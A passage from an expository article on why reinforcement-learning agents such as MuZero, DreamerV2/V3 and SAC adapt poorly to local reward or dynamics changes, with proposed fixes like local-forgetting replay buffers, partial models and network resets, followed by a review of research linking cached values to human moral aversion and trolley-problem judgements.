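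The third planner updates states everywhere, but its model depends on the policy the agent was following when it learned the model. The model predicts where the agent will be two steps after an action, and that policy determines the second step. By the end of Phase 1, the policy took the agent towards T1. A step towards T2 was therefore usually followed by a step back, and the model came to predict that going towards T2 leaves the agent where it began. In Phase 2 the planner gets no new experience outside the zone to correct this prediction.

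Wan and colleagues call this the second failure mode, in which predictions depend on an old policy. A successor representation has the same weakness. It failed to value box Z because the learner had never gone there. The two-step planner shows that even a short forecast can cause the problem.

### Values that MuZero wrote down

MuZero learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by planning with a learned model. Van Seijen's group tested it on a version of Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill. MuZero did not adapt properly to the change at T1. According to the conference's summary of *The LoCA Regret*, MuZero is model-based in principle but does not make the best use of its model.

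Wan and colleagues think part of the problem is a variation of the first failure mode. Before each move, MuZero searches a limited number of steps ahead (five, in the Atari games) and uses a cached value for everything beyond. The search also produces an improved estimate of the current state's value. MuZero records this estimate in its replay buffer, the stored experience it continues to train on, along with the observation, action and reward.

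MuZero later trains its cached values on these records. The target for a state is the discounted sum of the rewards on the way to a later state in the trip and the value MuZero recorded there at the time. Suppose that in Phase 1 it searched from a state well outside the T1-zone and recorded a value of 4 (ignoring discounting). In Phase 2 it replays that part of the trip. There were no rewards on the way, so the target for the earlier state is 0 + 4, and more replay keeps training the cached value toward 4 no matter how well the model now predicts the reward of 1 at T1.

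A Dyna learner that replayed the same steps would use the current cached value of the later state, so a correction could spread. MuZero's replay buffer instead contains stale values, as well as any stale rewards. MuZero could avoid using the stale values by rerunning its search from the remembered states before training on them, but the new targets would only be as good as its model. Wan's group did not test this change in MuZero, so their explanation comes from reading the algorithm.

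### Old data and lost data

PlaNet uses its world model to plan when it has to choose an action. In Wan's experiments, each search ran through 25 rounds of 4,000 candidate plans, each 50 actions long. DreamerV2 instead trains a policy on trajectories simulated by its world model, then follows that policy without searching, so it is closer to Dyna.

Both agents controlled a simulated two-joint arm, which they saw as 64-by-64-pixel images. They could earn rewards by holding the tip of the arm on either of two targets in opposite corners. T1 was the target with a one-way boundary around it.

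Each agent normally keeps a large replay buffer and trains its model on random samples from it. The team ran one version of each agent with a buffer large enough to hold everything from the experiment. In another version, they emptied the buffer at the start of each phase and refilled it with 50 episodes of random movement. This required someone to know that the task had changed, which is help an agent wouldn't usually have.

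Neither agent adapted in Phase 2, whether or not the buffer was emptied. The team had tuned the most important settings, trying 32 combinations for DreamerV2, so bad tuning probably doesn't explain the failure.

Maps of the rewards that the world models predicted show what went wrong. With the full buffer, the model still predicted too much reward at T1, because it was training on old samples with a reward of 4 as well as new ones with a reward of 1. This is the third failure mode. A model that minimises its average squared error will predict the average of the samples. If a fraction f of its samples from T1 are old, it predicts

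4f + 1(1 − f) = 1 + 3f

T2 is worth 2, so, ignoring distance, the agent keeps preferring T1 until f, the fraction of its T1 samples that are old, drops below a third. To switch to T2, it needs more than two new samples from T1 for every old one.

With the buffer emptied, the model predicted the reward at T1 correctly but was completely wrong about the rest of the environment. The agent had no samples from outside the T1-zone, so the neural network lost what it had learned there. This is the fourth failure mode, which researchers have called *catastrophic forgetting* since 1989. A table doesn't have this problem, because correcting one entry doesn't change the others. In a neural network, many predictions depend on the same weights, so training on one place can change the predictions for all the others.

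Reducing one of the last two failure modes makes the other worse. A large buffer keeps outdated samples, while a small or freshly emptied one loses samples that are still correct. In Phase 2 the agent needs to discard what it knows about T1 and keep what it knows about T2, but an ordinary buffer distinguishes samples only by age, and the T1 and T2 samples are equally old.

A planner in the small maze needed only one look into box X to correct its model, but PlaNet's model was still wrong after 250,000 steps inside the T1-zone. A longer search could not have helped, because PlaNet evaluated every plan using the wrong rewards. An agent can therefore fail a revaluation test even though it plans at every step. Some overtrained rats may fail this way too, if they plan with an outdated estimate of the food's worth.

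The agents with full buffers also failed the control. Neither agent exceeded 80% of the best possible reward in Phase 3 under any setting, and DreamerV2 kept choosing the worse target even after much longer training. These agents had trouble with the new reward everywhere, so their poor scores in Phase 2 are not evidence of a special difficulty with updating values in distant states. The agents with emptied buffers did recover in Phase 3, when they could visit the whole environment again.

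*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) suggests why such capable agents have this weakness. Researchers usually judge them by how little experience they need to learn a single task, which requires a model to be accurate only along the routes the agent currently takes. After a change, the best route may run through places the agent has hardly visited since early in training.

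### A simpler model that adapts

The four failure modes suggest what an adaptive agent would need. Wan and colleagues tried to build such an agent for Mountain Car, with T1 at the top of the hill and T2 at the bottom of the valley. The car counted as reaching T2 only if it was almost stationary.

They started from linear Dyna, an algorithm by Sutton and others that computes each prediction as a weighted sum of features. The features came from several overlapping grids laid over the car's position and velocity. Each state switches on one cell in every grid, so learning about one state changes predictions only for nearby states, and the agent forgets little. Because it learns its model directly from each new experience, the agent doesn't need a replay buffer full of old rewards.

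The original linear Dyna still failed. Its simulated updates used imaginary states with only one active feature, but every real state has several. Wan's group changed it to draw from a buffer of states the car had visited. Old entries do no harm because they record only which states to update, and the current model supplies the rewards and transitions.

With this change, the agent earned close to the best possible reward in Phase 2, both when its actions always had their intended effects and when 30% or 50% of them had random effects. Sarsa(λ) did not adapt at any of these levels of randomness. However, the buffer of states had to be large. In the best setting it held 4 million entries, enough for the whole experiment. A small buffer soon filled with states from the T1-zone, and the agent went back to updating only those, as in the first failure mode.

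A set of grids works well for Mountain Car because only two numbers are needed to describe a state. When the team replaced the grids with neural networks, the agent again failed to adapt. They tried replay buffers of different sizes and a version that drew half its training samples from rewarding moves. Even the best combination gave a poor policy, and with longer training in Phase 2 the model completely lost its estimate of the reward at T2.

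### Forgetting only what is nearby

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues changed how the replay buffer discards samples. An ordinary buffer deletes its oldest sample, whereas theirs, called LoFo for "local forgetting", deletes the oldest sample from the neighbourhood of the new one once that neighbourhood is full.

In the two-box maze, a learner might keep one sample of each step. When it walks from room A into box X and finds a reward of 1, the new sample replaces the old one from room A, which had a reward of 10. The samples from the start and from room B stay, though they are just as old. New experience always replaces old experience of the same place, so the learner doesn't have to notice the change.

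With images, the agent first has to learn which states are neighbours. It begins by moving at random and trains a network f that turns each state into a list of numbers. For a state s, a state s′ that is one action away, and a random set of other states s̄, the training minimises

‖f(s) − f(s′)‖² + ( β − Σ ‖f(s) − f(s̄)‖² )²

The first term pulls s and s′ together. The second pushes the other states away until their squared distances from s add up to about β, a constant the researchers choose. Two samples then count as neighbours if the distance between their lists is below a threshold. After the first stage, the network f stays fixed.

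The researchers put the new buffer into the neural version of Dyna that had failed in Wan's experiments. With this buffer, Dyna came close to the best possible reward in Phase 2 of Mountain Car, but it failed with ordinary buffers of every size they tried. The new buffer also needed far fewer samples, about 30,000 at the end of the experiment compared with 4.5 million for the best ordinary buffer.

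They repeated the test in an 8-by-8 grid that the agent saw as an image. The new buffer held about 25,600 samples, roughly 100 for each of the 256 distinct states. Again, the agent adapted and stayed adapted only with this buffer. With two ordinary buffers, which had room for 900,000 and 1.8 million samples, the agent came close to the best reward for a while and then got worse. Those buffers must have held, for a time, enough new samples to correct T1 and enough old ones to preserve T2.

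Rahimi-Kalahroudi's group attribute the later decline to the loss of samples from Phase 1. That can't be right for the larger buffer, which had room for every sample in the experiment. More likely, samples from the rest of the grid made up a shrinking share of what the model trained on. If so, the agent has to train on old samples often enough as well as keep them.

PlaNet and DreamerV2 learn from sequences of steps, so deleting single samples would leave gaps in them. The researchers kept the sequences but erased the outdated rewards, so that the model no longer trained on those rewards. Both agents then adapted to the change at T1. DreamerV2 also adapted in a harder version where the targets moved to new positions in each episode.

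The reward predictions at the end of Phase 2 explain the difference. With a large ordinary buffer, DreamerV2's model predicted about 2.5 at T1, the average of equal numbers of old and new samples. With a small buffer, it correctly predicted 1 at T1 but no longer predicted the reward at T2 accurately. With the LoFo buffer, it predicted about 1 at T1 and was still accurate elsewhere.

This is good evidence that the world models had been the main obstacle, since the same agents succeeded once their models were right. It doesn't show that their planning would work in larger environments. Reaching a target with the arm took about 25 actions on average, and the researchers warn that longer journeys may also require better planning. Exploration was easy too, because random movement at the start was enough to learn which states were neighbours. Only the rewards changed, but if the connections between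 states change, the learned distances can become wrong and the agent would have to keep relearning them.

### A separate model for each region

In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) divided the model as well as the data. Their agent explores at random, groups states that give similar rewards and learns a *partial model* for each group. In every run it grouped the states into T1, T2 and everywhere else.

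A separate network detects rewards that don't match the agent's past experience. When the reward at T1 drops from 4 to 1, the agent identifies which group the surprising state belongs to, deletes that group's old samples and retrains only that group's partial model. It then updates its cached values using equal numbers of samples from all three groups, so that experience from the T1-zone doesn't outweigh the rest.

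In the simplest form, the agent has three complete models and needs about three times as much memory and computing time as the ordinary agent. Another form has one network with three separate reward outputs. After a change, the agent freezes everything except the output for the affected group. This form took about the same memory and time as the ordinary agent.

Alver's group tested the idea with PlaNet, Dreamer and the neural version of Dyna. All three adapted in Phase 2, much faster than the same agents did with a LoFo buffer. This is probably because a LoFo buffer replaces old samples one at a time as new ones arrive, whereas the tested agents clear them all as soon as they detect a change.

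Two other versions of the test are harder. In LoCA1, the rewards vary randomly around their usual averages, so a single surprising reward could be due to chance. LoCA2 adds a change in the transitions by making the T1-zone slippery in Phase 2, so that the agent slips there with a probability of 0.2. The results followed a similar pattern in both versions.

LoCA2 is still mainly a test of reward revaluation. The agent spends Phase 2 inside the slippery zone, so it experiences the new transitions directly, and from most other places it should head for T2 whether or not the zone is slippery. Adapting to swapped doors in the two-box maze is harder, because the new connections themselves reverse the best choice at the start.

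The method also relies on features of the test. The test's three distinct reward levels make it easy to divide the environment into groups, but rewards in many tasks vary more gradually. The network that detects changes trains on made-up rewards that the agent has never received. It should detect a fall from 4 to 1, but it might miss a fall from 4 to 2 because the agent has already received rewards of 2. The LoFo buffer avoids this problem because it replaces old samples whether or not the new ones are surprising.

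### Newer world models and language models

Alver and colleagues cite DreamerV3 among the agents they set out to improve, but the Dreamer agents in their comparison come from the 2023 experiments, which used DreamerV2. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, later versions up to DreamerV4 still train a policy on imagined trajectories. The conflict between old data and forgetting could therefore affect them too, though their shared design is much weaker evidence of this than a test would be.

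Other work with DreamerV3 examines how to detect a change. In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025), a trained world model predicted the agent's observations closely until the researchers altered part of the simulation. After they changed part of a robot arm, some predictions went wrong, while those for other parts of the arm stayed almost as accurate as before. Such errors could help an agent identify which part of its model to repair. The agent in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) starts retraining automatically when it detects unfamiliar conditions. Neither experiment tested whether an agent would choose correctly in places it has not revisited since the change.

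Language models can learn of a change from a sentence in the prompt, without retraining. *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) tested eight of them on planning problems, including routes, shortcuts and detours. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 and other leading models of the time invented routes that did not exist and got caught in loops. Those models are now long out of date. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) studied 11 models with up to about 70 billion parameters. Those with more than about ten billion could work out relationships that a prompt implied but did not state, such as who was whose granddaughter. They mostly stored each stated relationship as a separate link and combined the links only when a question required it. A learner that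 works this way should cope well with a changed link, because it has no stored conclusion to go out of date. But each prompt contained only two relationships, with no rewards and no change partway through, so the experiment did not test revaluation directly.

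## Deep agents held back by earlier training

The TD learner in the maze needed only two bad trips to recover. Deep agents can need far more new experience, partly because old rewards stay in their replay buffers. Long training can also leave the neural network itself bad at learning from new data, whatever the buffer contains.

### What a mixed buffer teaches

Suppose a network learns the value of entering box X from a buffer of past visits. A fraction f of the visits have the new reward of 1, and the rest have the old reward of 10. Like the world models that mixed old and new rewards at T1, the network learns the average, which is 10 − 9f. Box Y is worth 4, so the agent prefers Y only when 10 − 9f is below 4, which requires more than two thirds of the recorded visits to be new. If the buffer holds 300 old visits to X and never deletes any, the agent has to make over 600 visits to what is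 now the worse box. If the buffer has room for only 300 visits and each new one replaces the oldest, the agent has to make over 200.

Old records can still be worth keeping if the change was small, because averaging over more records reduces the effect of chance. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for this trade-off. Suppose the buffer holds N records, of which a fraction ρ are out of date, and the newest w records include a smaller out-of-date fraction ρ_w. If M is the size of the change and σ² is the variance of the noise, training on only the newest w records lowers the expected squared error by

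(ρ² − ρ_w²)M² − σ²(1/w − 1/N)

The first term is the gain from dropping outdated records, and the second is the error added by having fewer records. Suppose the buffer holds 1,000 visits to X, only the latest 100 came after the change, and the rewards vary with a standard deviation of 10. Discarding the 900 old visits helps if the average reward has changed by more than about 1.05. A fall from 10 to 1 is large enough, but after a fall from 10 to 9.5, discarding them makes the estimate worse. The formula describes a simple average, so it is only a rough guide for a neural network.

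### Delays between the box and the start

Even after the network learns the right value for box X, its value for turning Left can stay wrong. The old records of turning Left are still accurate, since the turn still gives no reward and leads to room A. But like the TD learner, the agent trains Left's value towards its own estimate for room A (called *bootstrapping*), so Left's value can't fall until room A's value does.

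Many deep agents add a further delay on purpose. They calculate these training targets with a *target network*, an older copy of the value network, because learning becomes unstable if the targets move with every update. If the agent refreshes the copy every 1,000 updates, the copy may still value room A at 10 for up to 1,000 updates after the main network has corrected it. In a longer maze, the correction may have to wait for another refresh at each step back towards the start. Other agents blend the copy gradually with the main network:

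copy ← (1 − τ) × copy + τ × main network

With τ at 0.005, half of an old error remains in the copy after about 138 updates.

An agent can shorten the delay with *n-step targets*, which add up the next n recorded rewards before using a stored value. When n is 2, the target for Left includes the reward in box X directly. But records of old trips then include the old reward of 10, so the records of turning Left are out of date too.

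More training on new experience eventually overcomes all these delays. Some networks, however, fail to improve even with plenty of new experience.

### The primacy bias

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues reported that deep agents can learn so much from their first experiences that they fail to learn from later ones. They trained soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used model-free agent, to make a simulated four-legged body run. One version collected 100 steps of experience and updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps before starting ordinary training. It still had not recovered after almost a million new steps.

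In a second, less extreme experiment, the agent made nine updates per step instead of the usual one, and it also performed badly. When the researchers gave its buffer to an identical agent with untrained networks, the new agent quickly approached the best possible performance. The buffer therefore contained enough information to solve the task, but the first agent's networks could not learn from it.

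The environment never changed in these experiments, so the agents' values were wrong but not stale. However, an agent with the same problem could also have trouble correcting stale values, even after collecting many new rewards.

Nikishin and colleagues' remedy was to periodically reset some or all of the network's layers to random values while keeping the buffer. They tested it on three agents.

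| Agent and tasks | Layers reset | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, moving simulated bodies | All, every 200,000 steps | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, moving simulated bodies seen as images | Last 3 of 7, every 200,000 steps | 569 | 762 |
| SPR, playing Atari games | Last of 5, every 20,000 steps | 0.380 | 0.478 |

Resets helped most when an agent trained heavily on each piece of experience. With 32 updates per step, they more than doubled SAC's score. On a task that SAC already solved reliably, they had no major benefit and caused brief drops in performance. Periodically emptying the replay buffer did a lot of harm, because a reset network relearns from the experience stored there.

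Resetting the network does not fix a mixed buffer. In the changed maze, a new network trained on the same records would again learn a value of 10 − 9f for box X.

Nikishin and colleagues blame the failure on overfitting to early data, which reinforces itself because an agent that behaves badly also collects less useful experience. *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (Hussing and Voelcker, 2024) instead blames value estimates that can grow without limit. Early in training, the agent has tried few actions, so its network has to guess the values of the others. Some guesses are too high, and bootstrapping spreads the errors to other values. The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network, makes this worse because its momentum carries earlier adjustments forward. With a form of normalisation that keeps the network's internal signals at a fixed size, agents could learn from many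 updates per step without any resets.

### Networks that stop learning

*Loss of plasticity* is a broader term for a network's declining ability to learn from new data, as distinct from catastrophic forgetting of old data. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) first demonstrated it without any rewards. They trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder, but the networks went from up to 88% correct on early tasks to little better than a simple linear network by the 2,000th, and some did worse than the linear network.

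In another test, a network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, starting with five and adding five at a time. At each stage, it trained on pictures of all the kinds introduced so far. By the end, its earlier training had left it 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same pictures.

The researchers then used PPO, a learning algorithm common in robotics, to train a simulated ant-like robot to walk, changing the friction of the floor every two million steps. The robot did well until the first change in friction and then got steadily worse. When the friction stayed constant, its performance improved for about three million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it was failing in every episode. PPO trains on recent experience and has no long-term replay buffer, so old data can't explain this failure.

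In the failing networks, most units had become dormant (almost never active), the connection weights had grown, and the remaining units had become more alike. Dohare and colleagues' main remedy, *continual backpropagation*, resets a few of the least useful units during training, based on the size of each unit's output and outgoing weights. In the test with 100 kinds of object, it reset about one of the 512 units in the last layer every 200 updates. With this method and a small penalty on large weights, the ant kept adapting to each new floor.

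Researchers still disagree about the cause. *AltNet* (2025) treats the primacy bias as one form of plasticity loss and describes the precise cause as unknown. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) tried to separate plasticity loss from runaway values. They trained SAC on three movement tasks and added random noise to its observations or actions. To measure how well the network could still learn, they periodically trained it to fit small random shifts in its own outputs. If the error on this test fell from 1 to 0.2 in a fixed number of updates, the network scored 0.8.

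Resets improved performance on the two harder tasks, and they helped more as observation noise increased. Plasticity fell most early in training. These results support the earlier work on resets. But in the worst failures, on the running task with the most observation noise, the values grew out of control, as Hussing and Voelcker's explanation predicts. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that keeping values stable matters more for SAC in noisy environments than preventing overfitting to early samples. On the easiest task, however, observation noise left networks better able to learn, so a general rule about when plasticity fails seems premature.

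Language models may have a related problem. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, found that reinforcement learning on a mixture of easy and hard reasoning problems mostly improved performance on the easy ones. Long training on hard problems extended what the models could solve but also made them forget how to solve some easy ones.

### A walker in doubled gravity

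*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) compared three ways an agent can respond to a change: discarding old data, resetting part of its network, or continuing to train. Yang first trained the agent DreamerV3 to make a simulated two-legged figure walk well, then suddenly doubled gravity or halved the gain of the motors, so that each command produced half the usual force.

The changed gravity or motors affect the walker wherever it goes, so the study, unlike a revaluation test, measures how quickly an agent relearns from direct experience.

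One version of the agent continued training with its full buffer of about 150,000 steps. Another kept its networks but cut its buffer to the latest 10,000 steps, so new experience soon replaced all the old. A third reset the parts of the world model that predict what happens next, but kept its policy and its way of encoding observations. Yang measured the average return (the total reward in an episode).

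| Change and time since it (frames) | Continued training | Discarded old data | Restarted dynamics model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled, 0–30,000 | 268 | 323 | 171 |
| Gravity doubled, 30,000–90,000 | 256 | 459 | 441 |
| Gravity doubled, whole period | 260 | 414 | 351 |
| Motor gain halved, 0–30,000 | 172 | 278 | 183 |
| Motor gain halved, 30,000–90,000 | 173 | 467 | 440 |
| Motor gain halved, whole period | 173 | 404 | 354 |

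The agent that continued training did not improve after either change, perhaps because its world model was still learning a mixture of old and new physics. Even at the end of the period, over 60% of the records in its buffer came from before the change.

The agent that discarded old data recovered fastest. The agent with the restarted model got worse at first, because it had to learn the dynamics from scratch, but later nearly caught up. Yang treats the final difference between the two as a tie. After the motor change, that difference was 56 points with one random seed, 23 with another and 2 with the third. Both agents remained far below the return of about 900 that the walker had earned before the change, though a weaker or heavier walker may not be able to earn that much.

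Yang's description is unclear about whether the restarted model also trained on the full old buffer. If it did, old records can't fully explain the first agent's failure, because a new model trained on the same records recovered. The existing network would then have been part of the problem, as in Nikishin's experiments.

### Detecting the change

In the main comparison, the program triggered each response at the known moment of the change. A real agent would have to notice the change itself. Yang's detector watches how badly the world model predicts the next state. This error also drifts during ordinary learning, so the detector compares each reading with the average of recent ones and keeps a running total:

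S ← max(0, S + z − 0.5)

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the latest error exceeds the recent average. Small excesses cancel out, but a lasting rise keeps adding to S until it passes 8 and the detector signals a change. If the error jumps to three standard deviations above average and stays there, each reading adds 2.5, so S reaches 10 on the fourth reading. The detector takes a reading every 100 frames, so it would respond in about 400 frames.

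In three runs with doubled gravity, the detector responded 200 to 1,000 frames after the change and gave no false alarms before it. Discarding old data at that point worked about as well as discarding them at the exact moment of the change. In the later window, the agent earned about 203 more reward than the one that continued training. Yang did not report the same test for the motor change.

Even after detecting a change, an agent may do better to keep its old data. When Yang increased gravity by only half, the agent that continued training returned to about 900, while the one that discarded its old data levelled off at about 716. Much of the old experience was still useful, and a rule of discarding data after every detected change would have lost it.

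All this evidence comes from one walking task with three random seeds. The runs are not fully independent, because they all started from the same trained agent. The large gap between discarding and continuing appeared with every seed, but it might depend on something particular to that agent.

### Changes that do not last

The companion study by Yang, Thompson and Konidaris used five seeds and added a condition in which the old physics kept returning. It compared training on the full buffer with training on only the latest 10,000 steps. A further agent kept a more diverse selection of old and new experience. These are the walker's average returns over the 90,000 frames after the change:

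| Change | Full buffer | Latest 10,000 steps | Diverse selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor gain halved for good | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One motor disabled for good | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Motor gain halved and restored every 20,000 frames | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Keeping only recent data helped after permanent changes but did harm when the old conditions came back. After a permanent change, a record's age shows whether it is out of date, but when conditions recur, an old record may describe the present better than a newer one. An agent that has just detected a change can't tell which kind it is. The diverse selection did at least as well as the better of the other two buffers after every change, although it reduced performance when nothing changed.

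The size of the change mattered here too. Discarding old data started to help somewhere between a 40% and a 50% loss of motor gain. The team also tried giving less weight to records that the current model predicted badly, but this did no better than the full buffer after a permanent change. A model trained mostly on old records will predict the new ones badly, so its errors are a poor guide to which records are out of date.

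A model's confidence can be misleading for a similar reason. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed agents that use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The standard estimate depends on where the agent has collected data and how noisy the measurements are, but it assumes that the environment stays the same. After the agent has visited a place many times, the model's estimated uncertainty there is low, even if most of the visits are out of date. A learner that chose between valuation systems by their certainty could therefore rely on this model when it should not. In a test with a pendulum whose motor suddenly weakened, agents that regularly emptied their buffer or kept only recent data recovered, while one that kept all its data did not.

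*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* reports faster recovery than Yang's, but from milder damage. When the researchers halved the gear ratio of one of the walker's joints, DreamerV3 retrained without earlier data and was walking again within 10,000 steps, on average over ten runs. No agent in this experiment kept its old data, so we can't tell how much discarding the data helped. A real model car needed about 40,000 steps to adjust when it moved from simulation to the laboratory, but only about 10,000 after the researchers put socks over its rear wheels. One run with a simulated four-legged robot never became stable.

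The test with socks also showed a weakness in using prediction error to detect changes. The car's reward dropped by about 20%, but the average error hardly rose because the clearest error was in a single measurement, the car's turning speed. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* likewise found that noise in the average hid some changes, and it recommends watching individual measurements.

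None of these detectors can respond to a change that the agent never encounters. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) tested DreamerV2 in a grid maze with lava. The agent adapted fully when harmless lava became dangerous. But when dangerous lava became safe and opened a shortcut, it never found the new route in any useful way, and its reward did not improve. Like Sutton's Dyna-Q in the shortcut maze, it had no error to detect along its old path. Discarding old data would not have supplied the missing experience. Some exploration methods that Balloch tested separately did help the agent find a shortcut of this kind, by giving it a reason to try the lava again.

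## People who recoil from acts they know to be harmless

When a full rat presses a lever for pellets it no longer wants, the pressing does the rat no good, so the learned value behind it seems mistaken. It is harder to say this about a person who hates the idea of hitting someone and also hates the idea of hitting a plastic doll. The dislike may have begun as a prediction of pain and punishment, which would be wrong for a doll. But the person may also simply care about not hitting people.

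### Pretend attacks in a laboratory

In *Simulating Murder* (2012), Cushman, Gray and colleagues asked volunteers to carry out five pretend attacks. Each volunteer hit a man's shin with a hammer (he wore a plastic pipe under a false trouser leg), smashed a rubber hand with a rock, fired a replica gun into the man's face, drew a rubber knife across his throat and smacked a realistic baby doll against a table. Before each act, the experimenter explained that it was pretend and would harm nobody, and the volunteer then spent a minute holding the object and thinking about using it.

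A second group watched an experimenter do the same acts. A third group made similar movements without a victim, such as hammering an imaginary nail, cutting a cardboard loaf and smacking a hand broom against a table. The researchers recruited 108 people. One refused to do any of the acts, and the researchers excluded another 33 from the bodily measurements because of equipment faults, errors and implausible readings.

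The main measurement was total peripheral resistance, which rises when blood vessels tighten, as they do in unpleasant kinds of stress:

resistance = 80 × average blood pressure / output of the heart

Someone with an average blood pressure of 90 whose heart pumps five litres a minute has a resistance of 1,440. The table gives the average change from each person's resting level.

| Group | Before the acts | After the acts | Before the first act only |
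|---|---|---|---|
| Performed pretend attacks | +75 | +47 | +90 |
| Watched pretend attacks | +34 | +10 | +31 |
| Performed harmless actions | +29 | −28 | +30 |

People who performed the attacks reacted significantly more than either of the other groups. The difference appeared before the first act, so physical effort can't explain it.

Cushman and colleagues compare two explanations. If people dislike the outcome, the thought of an injured man should upset watchers as much as attackers. If they dislike the act itself, attackers should react more. Attackers did react more on one bodily measure, but both groups reported similar increases in negative feelings. Attackers also have more reason to worry that the hammer will miss the pipe or that the experimenter will think badly of them. These worries are predictions about outcomes, which a planner could also make.

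The aversion isn't quite a stale value either, because hitting a real shin still hurts and the value remains right for the situations in which people presumably learned it. People wrongly apply it to a pipe inside a trouser leg because the pipe looks like a leg, much as a second maze with an empty box can look like the first. The experiment had no training phase, so nobody observed how the aversion formed.

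### Why the act might feel bad

In 2013 Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett separately proposed that cached values help explain why people recoil from acts they know to be harmless. A child who hits or pushes people sees them cry and gets punished, so these actions acquire negative cached values. Those values can still count against the action in adulthood, even when the person's model of the situation correctly predicts that nobody will be hurt.

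Most people have never shot anyone, but *Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) suggests that they could learn the value of shooting by watching others, or by simulating its consequences, as a Dyna learner does. If so, thinking about new facts could be enough to change a cached moral response.

Crockett adds a third influence, a Pavlovian system that makes people hold back when they expect something unpleasant. People can learn to expect new unpleasant things, but the tendency to hold back is fixed, like a reflex. A choice depends on the sum of the three values. Suppose the planner values the hammer blow at +3 because it helps the experimenter, while the blow's cached and Pavlovian values are each −1. The total is +1, so the volunteer will probably strike the pipe but feel some reluctance.

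Both researchers wanted to explain judgements about the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In one version, you can flip a switch that diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, you can stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people accept flipping the switch but not pushing the man, although each act kills one person and saves five. Philosophers call judgements based on outcomes *consequentialist*, and judgements based on duties or rules about the acts themselves *deontological*.

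With invented numbers, suppose both acts are worth +4 to the planner, for the four extra survivors, and both have a Pavlovian value of −1. Pushing also has a cached value of −5, while flipping a switch has none. Pushing totals −2 and flipping the switch +3. If doing nothing is worth 0, a common rule for turning values into choices gives

P(act) = 1 / (1 + exp(−total))

which is about 12% for pushing and 95% for flipping the switch.

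People also judge it worse to use someone's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect, even when both cases involve a switch. Crockett explains this by *pruning*, a tendency to stop searching a branch of possible futures after reaching an unpleasant outcome. If the man is on a side track, a person can prune his death and still count the five lives saved by diverting the trolley. If the man's body has to stop the trolley, the five lives come after his death on the same branch, so pruning removes them too. On this account, the judgement comes from a distorted search and need not involve a cached value.

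### From aversion to moral judgement

Ayars (2016) objects in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?* that people dislike many actions without thinking them wrong. Her example is Sam, who is in his favourite café when an armed robber threatens the customers. He may dread cafés afterwards, but he won't condemn other people for visiting them. The volunteers who hated hitting the pipe presumably didn't think it was wrong either.

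Ayars suggests that people condemn an act when they both recognise that it breaks a rule and feel averse to it. This would explain why the footbridge case seems wrong and the pretend attacks do not. But it is less simple than Cushman's account, which was attractive because it needed no special moral rules. Haas (2019) defends the simpler approach, arguing that general valuation mechanisms can explain evidence that others take as a sign of rule-based moral reasoning.

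The bodily measurements only weakly support a link with moral judgement. Across all three groups, people whose blood vessels tightened more were less willing to sacrifice one person to save several in hypothetical dilemmas (a correlation of −0.32 among 71 people). In a separate experiment with 51 people, the reaction to a stressful task, counting backwards in sevens, predicted a similar judgement about equally well (−0.31). Since the counting task involves no harm, the correlations may reflect how strongly people react to stress in general. Performing the pretend attacks also had no significant effect on later judgements.

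Ayars describes a 2014 questionnaire study that measured the aversion more directly. People who disliked the thought of harmless acts such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife were more likely to condemn sacrificing one person for several. Distress at seeing injuries did not predict this judgement. However, Ayars points out that people who firmly believe in a rule against harming others might both dislike the stage knife and condemn the sacrifice, without the dislike causing the judgement.

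Ayars also doubts that the aversion comes from each person's history of reward and punishment. About 90% of people condemn pushing the man, and children as young as three do too. Boys see and take part in more violence than girls, so if the aversion grew with experience of violence and its consequences, men should be less willing than women to push. Among 8,778 people who answered such dilemmas online, men were slightly more willing. Ayars acknowledges that a small amount of childhood experience might be enough to produce the aversion in everyone, but nobody had shown how much it takes.

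People also judge pushing the man with a long pole as harshly as pushing him by hand, although few can have been punished for using a pole. Cushman can reply that people store values for abstract actions such as "harm a person". But flipping the switch also knowingly harms someone, and Ayars sees no clear evidence that children usually face worse consequences for harm they intend than for harm they only foresee. For example, a child who knowingly breaks three vases to reach a fourth still gets into trouble.

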